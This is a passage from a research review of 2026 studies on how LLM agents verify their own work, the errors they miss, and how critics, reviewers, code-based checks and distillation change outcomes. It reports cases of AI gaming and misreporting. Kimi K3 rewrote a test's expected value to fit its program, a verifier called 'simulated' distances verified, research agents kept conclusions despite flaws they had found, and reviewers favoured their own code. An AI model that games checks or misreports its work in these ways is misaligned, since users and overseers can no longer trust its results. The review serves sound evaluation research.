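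Most of these experiments plant one error, often early in the run. In *When Tools Lie*, 96% of the false results came on the first tool call. Natural runs can contain several errors, including two that agree with each other. The agent also has fewer steps left to discover an error that occurs late.

Kraishan's false numbers differed from the true ones by 20% to 60%. An agent would probably notice a smaller change, such as 81,000 for 84,000 in the census example, less often. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their tests because the agents would have had no evidence that the values were old. This was sensible for a test of recovery, but it excludes a common kind of silent error that is especially hard to detect.

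Planted errors also come from outside the model, whereas many natural ones come from the model's own misreadings. A model that misread a date may well misread it again as the verifier, so a test with planted errors could overestimate how many of its own mistakes the model would catch. Tao and Yin say they have not tested naturally occurring errors, and *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* cites separate work that questions how much fault-injection tests can prove.

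## What records of agent runs show about missed errors

Researchers know where a planted error is, but when an agent makes its own errors in an ordinary run, someone has to work out afterwards where each one began, whether a check exposed it and what the agent did next. Several 2026 studies do this for recorded runs, mostly using language models to read them.

### Ten agents that check their own work

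The record of a run shows what an agent concluded from its check, but not whether the solution was correct at that moment. Luo and colleagues tested this for ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks that each model attempted three times. Three LLM judges read each record and marked the tool call after which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then reran the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and graded the result with the benchmark's official grader. About 96% of the 2,669 runs reached a complete solution, and 98% of the replays produced a valid grade.

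One task was to finish a computer-checked proof that n + m = m + n. GLM-5.2 wrote a full proof and ran the proof checker, which rejected one line. The agent corrected that part, ran the checker again and stopped when the proof passed. The study counts this as a wrong first solution whose error the agent detected and repaired.

| Measure | Average | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent then checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
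| Wrong solutions that the check flagged | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Correct solutions that the check passed | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Flagged solutions that were wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Wrong, flagged solutions that ended up right | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents checked their work even though the harness's basic prompt included no instruction to do so. But listing a file or printing its contents counted as a check, so a pass could mean only that the file existed. This is probably one reason why barely half of the passed solutions were correct.

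The flags look more reliable than the passes partly because, on average, 68% of first solutions were wrong. Random flags would therefore have been right 68% of the time.

The stronger models flagged a smaller share of their errors. The four with the highest final accuracy (77% to 79%) flagged 49% to 58% of their wrong solutions, while the other six flagged 63% to 72%. Strong models may fix their simpler mistakes before they have a complete solution, leaving subtler ones for the check. A solution that passed GPT-5.5's check was still more likely to be correct than one that passed the small Qwen3.5-9B's, because GPT-5.5 was right far more often before the check. But a pass multiplied the odds of a correct solution by only about 1.8 for GPT-5.5, compared with about 3 for Qwen3.5-9B. The strong models were better at repair, fixing 68% to 76% of the errors they flagged, while the others fixed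 24% to 55%.

Two labelling rules affect the detection rate in opposite directions. An error counts as flagged if a check's output revealed it, even if the agent overlooked it at first, which overstates how much the agents noticed. But the labels cover only the first round of checks, before any repair, so errors the agent found later do not count as flagged.

### Why the accuracy gain does not measure a verifier prompt

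The terminal agents' average accuracy rose from 31.9% for the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the run. This is not a good reason to expect a similar gain from a verifier prompt like the one in OctoTools, which only reads a memory. The terminal agents gathered new evidence by compiling code, running tests and querying live services, and they could immediately fix the errors they found.

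The starting point also makes the gain look larger. The judges had to mark the earliest attempt at the whole task as the starting point, even if the agent later called it preliminary. Some agents were therefore still drafting at that point, so part of the gain comes from work they would have done anyway.

The published rates give a rough idea of how much came from flagged errors. For each model, the share of first solutions that were wrong, times the detection rate, times the repair rate, gives the points gained by repairing errors that the first round of checks exposed. The average is about 18.5 points. The other 7 or so, net of any correct solutions the agents broke, came from wrong solutions that the first round had not flagged. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the repairs account for only about 20 of its 37 points. (The figures are approximate because final accuracy also includes runs without a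 gradable first solution.)

Across the ten models, the repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how much recovery matters. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because repaired solutions count toward final accuracy and a more capable model will tend to do better on both measures.

### Contradicting evidence that agents did not use

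*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) is the study most directly relevant to memory. It examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions that require web searches and other tools. Anthropic's Claude read the full record of each run, identified the earliest error that contributed to the failure, and then looked for anything before the failure that contradicted that error.

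In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and a visible failure was two thirds of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first affected "task and knowledge state", such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. A verifier reading the memory would usually have had many chances to notice the error.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), agents either didn't mention evidence that was in their input (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one of these 60 runs, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

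Most of these errors therefore left evidence in the record, and checking that record more carefully could in principle have prevented many of the failures. It is uncertain how many, because the annotator knew that each run had failed and was looking for a contradiction, while a verifier in the middle of a run has to pick out the discrepancy that matters from all those that don't. The study includes no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often they also contain contradicting evidence, or how many false alarms a stricter verifier would raise.

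In 55% of the runs by Magentic-One, one of the six systems, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent before it could respond, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Magentic-One also had the highest share of runs with contradicting evidence, at 90%.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the false information and only four removed part of it. Typically the coordinating agent noticed a loop and changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. The lack of complete fixes is partly due to the sample, which contains only failed runs, because a run that recovered fully would usually have succeeded. The runs still show how an agent can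 respond to a warning without correcting its memory.

### Where the errors began in 44 wrongly approved results

In 44 of the 95 runs, a verifier approved faulty work. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced these errors to five origins and argue that the right check depends on the origin. They give examples for some origins, and the last column applies the idea to all five.

| Origin of the error | Runs | What the verifier needed to examine |
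|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 | The evidence behind the decision, judged afresh |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 16 | Whether the claim has a source |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 6 | Whether the task matches the user's question |
| Misread observation | 4 | The original tool output |
| Defective instructions at the start | 2 | What the user meant, which the record may not show |

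A wrong decision is hard to catch because a verifier that receives the same information may make the same decision again.

Fabricated entries can look like sourced ones. Some agents passed a tool placeholder text, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. The log then contains a genuine tool call and result, and only the command reveals the problem. A close reading could find such an error in the OctoTools memory, which includes commands, but not in a memory that holds only results.

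Most handoff errors occurred when a manager gave its team a garbled or different task. The team may have solved the task it received correctly, so a verifier that reads only that version will miss the error. This weakness affects HEART's verifier but not OctoTools's.

To check for a misread observation, the model has to reread the tool's output, which is possible only if the harness has kept it. If the model is told only to "verify the result," it must work out which check the case requires.

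### Flaws that agents found and left in place

A much larger set of records contains runs similar to the 19 in which an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight combinations of model and harness 100 research tasks based on published papers. Each run ended with the agent reviewing its own report. A separate judging agent then went through the complete files of all 800 runs, including code, data and logs.

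In 660 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical problem during its review but still reported the same conclusion. In 486 runs, it left contradicting evidence unaddressed. One agent worked out that the baseline in its forecasting study was broken, did not make the one-line fix, and opened its abstract with a claim that relied on that baseline.

Fei and colleagues point out that a self-review only adds text, and that these systems did not require the report to change in response. OctoTools does not require this either. They suggest that a harness could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

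One advantage of the 82.5% over the Who&When figures is that it covers every run, not only failures. But it depends heavily on what the judge considers critical, and published papers also report serious limitations without withdrawing their conclusions. The researchers have lower confidence in the group of labels that includes this one, because it requires more judgement than comparing a report with a file.

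### Earlier errors that agents built on

An agent also has to notice that something it accepted several steps ago was wrong. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 73 programming tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. Each task has two to ten stages, which the agent works through in one continuous session, building a feature in the first stage and extending it in the later ones. Hidden tests grade every stage, but the agent never sees the results and continues from its own code even if it is faulty.

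Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of complete features worked at the end. The new behaviour in a stage worked 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed and 22.6% if it had failed. Task difficulty explains little of this gap, since the figures were 72.6% and 29.0% in comparisons of different agents on the same stage of the same task. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later stages.

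In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The rate was about the same for the strongest agents, at 95.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 95.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents noticed an error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. The main obstacle here was noticing errors, whereas the research agents mostly failed to act on what they had found. This is possibly because a bug in code can often be fixed without changing much else, while a flaw in a study may mean redoing the work.

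Nobody asked these agents to check their earlier work, and each new specification directed them to the next task. The 94.9% therefore describes what agents do unprompted. A verifier that rereads the whole memory after each step might catch more errors, but one that judges only the latest result would not recheck earlier ones.

The agents' own tests barely predicted whether the hidden tests would pass. In 73.8% of stages, the last test the agent ran had passed. The hidden tests for new behaviour passed in 52.7% of those stages, against 50.4% of all stages. A pass was far more informative in the terminal-agent study, and timing may explain much of the difference, because Luo and colleagues looked at the first check of a solution. By the last check, an agent has already fixed the errors its tests can reveal, so the remaining errors are those its tests miss. Among stages that followed a failed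 stage and ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

In 321 of the 367 stages where the last self-test failed, agents dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. They made the easy check of first running the same test on the code they had started from in only 23 of those 321 stages. Many of the dismissals may have been correct, because 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test still passed the hidden tests.

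Even when agents wrote checks that covered all the acceptance criteria, which they did in 68.4% of stages, 45% of those stages failed. The first author examined 60 cases where such checks had passed and the previous stage had not failed, but the hidden tests still found an error. In 34 of them, a specification the agent had received stated the violated requirement explicitly, and in another 12 the requirement followed from the specifications. The agents had checked the right requirement but misunderstood it. A completeness check on a memory can go wrong in the same way if the verifier finds an entry for each part of the question but misreads one part.

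### Why self-checks passed in 249 faulty programs

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined how agents checked their own code. Six models wrote programs for finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it deforms. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) failed an independent evaluation, and all 249 of those runs included some form of self-check.

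LLM judges sorted the weaknesses of these checks into six categories. One run can belong to several.

| Weakness in the self-check | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 182 | 73.1% |
| Checks of general properties served as proof of correctness | 175 | 70.3% |
| Test and program shared the same mistake or unchecked assumption | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 | 12.0% |
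| The agent changed the program after its last test | 15 | 6.0% |
| The test was too lenient to detect meaningful errors | 11 | 4.4% |

The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 137 runs. On a task about vibrating structures, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. On the same task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and that rigid movements gave the right response. Many incorrect programs also pass these checks, and GLM-5.2's program failed on the distorted shape too. Similarly, an agent's memory can contain no contradictions and still be wrong, as the wrong city in the census example showed.

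In the third category, Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate its test's expected results. The program passed this test but failed four of the five independent checks. Kimi K3 also changed a test to fit its program. It had worked out a correct expected value, but when its program gave a different result, it replaced the value with a calculation that matched the program.

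GPT-5.6 Luna once set a tolerance larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed. In another run, it revised its program after the tests had passed and submitted the new version without testing it.

These percentages cover only the failed submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not analyse the 677 correct ones, whose tests may have been just as narrow. The table therefore shows how faulty programs got past the checks, but not how much broader tests would lower the failure rate.

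Another part of the study suggests that writing a correct program and testing one are partly separate skills. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at writing the programs without running them, getting 87.1% correct. When asked to write tests that accept a correct program and reject known faulty ones, it succeeded 49.9% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra reached 82.6%.

### What agents usually catch and what they miss

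Agents usually catch errors that interrupt the work. They don't have to look for a compiler message or a crash, and they can't easily continue until they respond to it. Engineering faults such as crashes and broken commands made up 7.9% of the problems that Fei and colleagues' judge found in the 800 research runs. Agents also catch many wrong results that fail a specific test, as the terminal agents did, though they repair only about half of them.

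Agents usually miss errors that can be found only through a comparison the task doesn't require. The comparison may be between two entries in the record, between a report and the files it is based on, or between the current code and a requirement from three stages earlier. In each case the agent had the material but didn't compare it. A shared misreading is harder to catch, because the agent can make the comparison and still get the wrong result.

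This suggests that, of the six kinds of memory error, a verifier prompt could help most with conflicting entries, fabricated entries whose commands are still in the log, and miscopied or misread values whose original output is still available. Missing facts should be easier to catch, provided the verifier reads the question correctly. The verifier can't catch a false tool result if nothing contradicts it. Some of the failed runs in Who&When may involve such results, since 27 of the 95 contained no evidence against the error.

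### How far to trust the labels

Most of these findings, except those from hidden tests and graders, rest on a language model's reading of the record of a run. The studies differ in how well they checked those readings against human judgments.

| Study | Human check of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 20 runs | Individual judges fully correct on 77–87% |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | None directly | Origin of the error within one step of an existing human label in 52 of 88 runs |
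| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 180 stages, labelled blind by the first author | 93% agreement on whether the agent noticed an earlier error |
| Fei and colleagues | 50 runs | Agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance |
| Hamdi and colleagues | Manual review while defining the categories | No accuracy figure, and the three judges fully agreed on 104 of 249 runs |

Wang, Wu and colleagues have the strongest check, but their benchmark comes from Tencent, whose Hunyuan 4 Preview was both one of the ten agents and one of the three judges. Hunyuan 4 Preview had the lowest rate of unnoticed errors among the agents, at 90.2%.

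Most of the evidence also comes from programming tasks. Code can be run, and a project usually has some specification to test it against, but a fact from a web page often can't be checked in either of these ways. The Who&When runs are the closest to the question-answering agents that use a memory verifier. They are also the oldest, from a collection published in 2025, and humans checked their labels the least rigorously.

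None of the studies randomly assigned runs to include or omit a check. The records also contain too few unchecked runs to compare the two groups after the fact. The terminal agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions, leaving about a dozen unchecked runs out of more than 2,500.

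## Reviewers with a different view, with tools or with training

An agent that checks its own work often repeats the misreading that caused the error. Designers have therefore tried using an *independent reviewer*, a separate model call with its own context that judges work it did not produce. They have also given verifiers tools and trained models to check better. Any of these changes may provide new evidence about the result or only another opinion based on the same evidence. Most of the experiments involve code, where a reviewer can run the result.

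### Four levels of checking in a coding agent

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of building checks into a coding agent, at four levels:

- *Initial instructions*: the agent's first prompt includes a request to run its work and read the output before finishing.
- *Reminders*: the harness repeats this request during the run, after the agent has edited files.
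- *Completion gates*: when the agent tries to finish, the harness sends it back to recheck its own work.
- *Independent review*: a separate model, the critic, tests the finished work and returns a list of faults for the agent to fix.

They tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less to run than most of them. It received the task and the agent's changes, and could run its own tests in the agent's workspace but not alter the work. If the critic objected, the agent revised its work once, and the harness accepted the revised version without another review.

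The agents attempted about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, the second of which is a set of reported problems in real software projects. Without added checks, they solved 55.1% of the TerminalBench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the average change across the seven models, and the cost as a multiple of a run without added checks.

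| Design | TerminalBench, in points | SWE-bench, in points | Cost, TerminalBench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Gate: recheck your work | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13× (best version) | 1.20× (best version) |
| Gate: the task is not complete | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
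| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

Zhang and colleagues recommend the critic and advise against having the agent recheck its own work at the end, because the gains are small for the tokens it uses. Reminders use the fewest tokens, since agents that received them tended to write less.

### A rejection with no check behind it

One of the completion gates is a useful comparison for the critic. When the agent first tried to finish, the harness sent it a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run. Agents received the same message whether their work was right or wrong, so it contained no information about the result.

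The best version of this empty rejection still raised accuracy by 6.0 points on TerminalBench and 6.2 on SWE-bench, compared with 9.5 and 6.6 for the best critics. On SWE-bench, the critic's small lead comes from one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which gained 17.2 points with the best critic and 3.4 with the empty rejection. The other six models gained an average of 6.7 points with the empty rejection and 4.8 with the best critic.

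Two runs by MiniMax-M2.5 show how a critic's report and an empty rejection can lead to the same repair. The task was to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that contain an IP address. The agent's pattern wrongly required the date to come after the address. In one run, the critic tested a line with the date first and reported the failure, and the agent fixed the pattern. In the other, the agent received the empty rejection, wrote more tests and found the same error itself.

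Part of a critic's apparent benefit may therefore come from making the agent try again, as in the experiments where a plain retry did as well as a verification prompt. The critic still did better than the empty rejection on TerminalBench, and it clearly saved work on both benchmarks, because an agent with a critic resumes work only after an objection, whereas the empty rejection sends every agent back. After an empty rejection, the median agent took 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model.

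More checking can also damage correct work. In a task to set up a web server that publishes files from a code repository, Kimi K2.7 Code was asked to recheck. It published test content, left it in place, and failed the task.

### How much the critic should see

A critic can judge only the agent's changes, or it can also read the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Zhang and colleagues tested both options on the coding benchmarks with two prompts. One tells the critic to work from the requirements, and the other also tells it to try to disprove the agent's claims.

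They also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as making a playable game or an interactive 3D lamp. Human raters compared the results of a checked run and an unchecked run by the same model, without knowing which was which. *Net preference* is the percentage of comparisons that the checked version won minus the percentage it lost.

| Measure | Critic sees the changes | Critic also sees the trajectory |
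|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench accuracy, two prompts | +5.9 and +6.9 | +8.4 and +9.5 |
| SWE-bench accuracy, two prompts | +5.1 and +6.6 | +6.1 and +3.9 |
| VisualBench net preference | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| VisualBench, critic required to view the result | +23.8 | +21.6 |

The evidence for hiding the trajectory from the critic comes mainly from VisualBench. On TerminalBench, the critic did better when it saw the trajectory, and on SWE-bench, whether seeing it helped depended on the prompt. Reading the trajectory also raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43% on the coding benchmarks.

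Qwen3.8-Max also inflates the VisualBench averages. Its net preference was +82.8 with the shorter input and +71.1 with the trajectory, while the other six models averaged about +11 and +4. Without Qwen3.8-Max, the gap between the two designs is about the same, but the benefit of having a critic with the shorter input is roughly half as large.

Requiring the critic to look at the finished page or game nearly closed the gap. A critic that reads a long account of how the agent built something may accept it too readily, and looking at the result gives the critic independent evidence.

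A coding critic can do without the trajectory because it can run the program. A memory verifier for a question-answering agent needs the recorded tool results, because they are the evidence. Without them, it could not discover that the agent stored 84,000 as 48,000. A better way to shorten its input would be to keep the question and the original tool results but hide the agent's plan and reasoning, since the plan misled the OctoTools verifier in the baseball example. These experiments do not test that version.

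Adding critics helped a little more. On TerminalBench, one critic gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per run, and four separate critics gave 65.8% at $0.62. Four successive rounds with one critic reached 66.1% but cost $0.77, because the agent had to resume the task between rounds. All the critics were copies of the same model, so they probably missed many of the same errors.

### Ten reviewers that could barely tell right from wrong

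Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested the reviewer's verdicts directly. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 coding requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent works through each chain on its own code. Hidden tests grade its work on every request, and the agent never sees the results.

They took 1,090 wrong implementations that agents had submitted as finished in these runs and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. For each review, the reviewer started in a fresh workspace, could write and run tests, and was limited to 60 model calls.

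| Reviewer | Wrong implementations accepted | Correct implementations rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 42% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 |

The seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict ones, all OpenAI models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The strict reviewers caught more errors only because they rejected more implementations, both correct and wrong, and no model had a J above 0.15.

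Even for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, acceptance multiplied the odds that an implementation was correct by only about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the terminal agents' first checks of their own solutions. However, the terminal agents were checking fresh solutions, while the BOBA reviewers saw only work that an agent had already decided was finished, so the easier errors were mostly gone.

The reviewers had tools, and their tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but rarely covered the fault. Even Opus 5.5 wrote tests that the wrong implementation failed and its correct counterpart passed for only 12.8% of the pairs.

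The OpenAI models were much more lenient with their own work, even though nothing identified it as theirs. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct ones. Both rates shifted by about 30 points when they reviewed another model's work, so they became stricter but little better at telling correct implementations from wrong ones. Choosing a reviewer from a different company would not fix this by itself.

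### How a poor reviewer can still raise accuracy

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final work, while Cuadron and Gupta measured the accuracy of the reviewers' verdicts. A reviewer that often judges wrongly can still raise the accuracy of the final work if agents seldom damage correct work when the reviewer wrongly flags it.

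Cuadron and Gupta measured that damage by randomly rejecting correct submissions from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. About 2% of the needless repair rounds broke the work. In separate tests, agents told only that verification had failed fixed a third to a half of their real errors in one round.

These rates can make even a very poor reviewer useful. GPT-6 Astra flagged about 60% of wrong implementations and 58% of correct ones. If agents fix a third of the flagged errors and break 2% of the flagged correct work, the check raises accuracy for any agent that starts below about 94%. If they broke 50% of it, the check would help only agents that start below about 40%. The rates come from separate experiments, so the 94% is only a rough guide, but the calculation may also explain why an empty rejection can help.

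False alarms add up over a long project. If a reviewer wrongly rejects half of 20 correct submissions, the agent makes ten needless repairs. If each repair has a 2% chance of breaking something, there is about an 18% chance that at least one does. In the simulations, rejecting a tenth of correct submissions lowered the share of chains completed by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half cancelled most of the benefit of real error reports.

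The feedback also differed. The critic in the first study described what had failed, often with a runnable example, while the BOBA reviewers only had to accept or reject. When Cuadron and Gupta named the failing tests to the agent, one message helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. A specific failure is new evidence even for the model that wrote the code, because it contradicts the model's earlier assessment of its work.

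The errors probably differed too. In the first study's unchecked TerminalBench runs, agents ran a recognised check after only 6% to 14% of their file-editing turns, so a critic had simple mistakes to find. In BOBA, nearly every model failed most often by breaking behaviour that the request did not mention. To catch that, a reviewer has to guess which older feature to test.

A reliable outside signal was more useful than these reviewers' judgement. Telling the agent only that verification had failed, whenever the hidden tests failed, raised the average share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. This added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, while the unassisted agents used a median of 182 to 739. The share of chains in which a working feature broke at some point also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, because agents sometimes damaged other code while making repairs.

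### Checks written as code

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of tool-based checking in *CRITIC*. The model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool such as a search engine or Python interpreter, and revises it using the result. They found that self-criticism without tools gave small gains at best and sometimes made answers worse.

The model still has to decide what to check. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move this decision to the start of the task. Their system, VeriMAP, has a planner that divides the task into subtasks and writes tests for each one. Some tests are Python code and others are written criteria for a model to judge. If a result fails any test, the agent tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner makes a new plan.

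The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks, both now old models. The table compares VeriMAP with a similar planning system without checks, the same system with a general tool-using verifier, and GPT-4.1 alone.

| Benchmark | Plan, no check | Plan, general verifier | VeriMAP | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions over news articles) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
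| HumanEval (short programs) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

A specific test can catch an error that a general verifier misses. In one competition problem, the agent had to find any value of x that is never a solution of an equation, whatever the value of a second number, a. The agent rearranged the equation into a fraction and answered −2 and 2, because both make the denominator zero. The general verifier approved this answer. VeriMAP's Python test, which needed only the equation given in the question, put both values back into it and found that −2 is a solution for every a. The agent then tried again and correctly answered 2.

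The general verifier did not help on the harder programs. It wrongly passed a result on 71.6% of those tasks, exactly the share the system got wrong, so it seems to have approved every wrong program. VeriMAP wrongly passed 23.0% and wrongly rejected 21.6%. Since only 40.5% of its programs were correct, it seems to have rejected at least half of the correct ones.

Catching errors doesn't explain all of VeriMAP's advantage. Xu and colleagues also ran each system for a single pass in which, according to their description, a failed check triggered no retry. VeriMAP still led the general-verifier system by 2.2 to 8.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Writing tests in advance may produce clearer plans, and the fixed format VeriMAP requires for results passed between agents may also help. In the full version, VeriMAP made more attempts than the general-verifier system on both harder benchmarks,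 averaging 1.85 plans per task on BigCodeBench-Hard compared with 1.07.

Of these benchmarks, MultiHopRAG is the closest to the work of an agent with a memory verifier, and its results are the least encouraging. VeriMAP led the general verifier by only 0.6 points with GPT-4.1 as planner. With OpenAI's o3 it trailed by 10.0 points, and with Claude Sonnet 4 by 14.4, which put it below the system with no checks. Xu and colleagues suggest that writing a good plan may be harder than answering the question directly, but that doesn't explain why the general verifier, which also works from a plan, did better.

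The type of test may matter more. On the harder programs, the planner's tests ran as Python about 14 times per task. On MultiHopRAG, they averaged 0.25 Python tests and 7.4 written criteria for a model to judge. Even with more criteria, the result still depends on a model's judgement, although this model could also search the articles.

A harness could run more code-based tests on a memory. It could require each stored figure to appear in the tool result it came from, which would catch the swapped digits in the census example. Another test could redo the percentage calculation, but neither test would catch a count for the wrong city.

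Xu and colleagues put VeriMAP's extra cost at roughly a tenth of a cent per task. The cost stays that low only if a cheap model does most of the work, and it is harder to justify on simple tasks that a single agent already handles well.

### Checks learned from labelled answers

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) develops its checks from answers already labelled correct or incorrect, whereas a planner writing tests in advance doesn't know which mistakes the agent will make. A model writes several small sets of Python checks, and software measures how well each set predicts the labels. The model then revises the checks using examples they got wrong, over 20 rounds of search. The final sets contain one to six checks.

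The labels add new information, but the most important practical test is whether the checks help a model that doesn't have the labels. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave GPT-4.1 the best sets of checks as tools and told it to use at least one before answering.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Without checks | With checks | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 36.7% | 43.3% | +6.6 |
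| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 182 | 39.0% | 42.9% | +3.9 |
| ComplexFuncBench (multi-step tool use) | 240 | 61.7% | 63.3% | +1.6 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 300 | 34.7% | 51.7% | +17.0 |

The 17-point gain is on instructions such as format requirements, which a program can often check exactly. The gains on AIME and ComplexFuncBench are about four tasks each. No test had GPT-4.1 review its draft without the checks, so some of the improvement could come from the review itself.

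The published checks give another reason to doubt the AIME result. The main one compares the answer with a "reference answer" that another step must supply. If this came from the benchmark, GPT-4.1 was using a hidden answer key. If a model produced it by reading the problem and the draft, as the published prompts suggest, the Python code is comparing one model's answer with another's, so the check still depends on a model's judgment.

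The checks for ComplexFuncBench are closely tied to that benchmark. One requires a successful call to the taxi search tool if the request contains words such as "taxi". Another rejects any final message that asks the user for missing information. That may help on a benchmark whose tasks contain everything the agent needs, but it would harm an assistant that should ask when a request is unclear.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also applied the checks to answers from a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and many of the checks still predicted the labels fairly well. But the second model answered the same problems, so this is evidence that the checks transfer between models, not that they work on new tasks.

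Most of the computation happens before the checks are in use. The search tries 27 combinations of settings, each with 20 rounds and two model calls per round, or about 1,080 calls for each model and benchmark. Running the finished Python code takes little compute, but a model must first extract the fields the code needs from each answer. The search could be worthwhile for an agent that handles thousands of similar questions. It makes less sense for varied research questions, where few labelled answers exist and each question may need a different check.

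### Training an agent on its own mistakes

Luo and colleagues trained terminal agents to find and repair more of their errors, instead of adding a reviewer. They used *distillation*, in which a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher. The student first writes a solution, the teacher checks and repairs it, and the student learns from those checks and repairs.

Starting from the student's solution matters because a strong teacher working alone would seldom make the student's typical mistakes, so its runs would contain few examples of how to find and fix them. The trained students gained 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points over their base models.

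This gain may have come from something other than better checking. A teacher's repair is also an example of a correct solution, so the student may learn to write better first drafts or to fix more of the errors it already detects. Comparing the trained and untrained models on one fixed set of right and wrong solutions would separate these effects. It would also show whether the student had become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones or only more likely to call any solution wrong, as the strict BOBA reviewers were.

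Distillation moves most of the compute into training, since the teacher isn't needed once the student is in use. A trained agent may still use more compute on each task if it has learned to run more tests.

A terminal agent can use better checking habits immediately because it can run another test. A memory verifier might also learn to compare stored figures with the original tool results, but it would still need another tool call to correct a count that is wrong but plausible.
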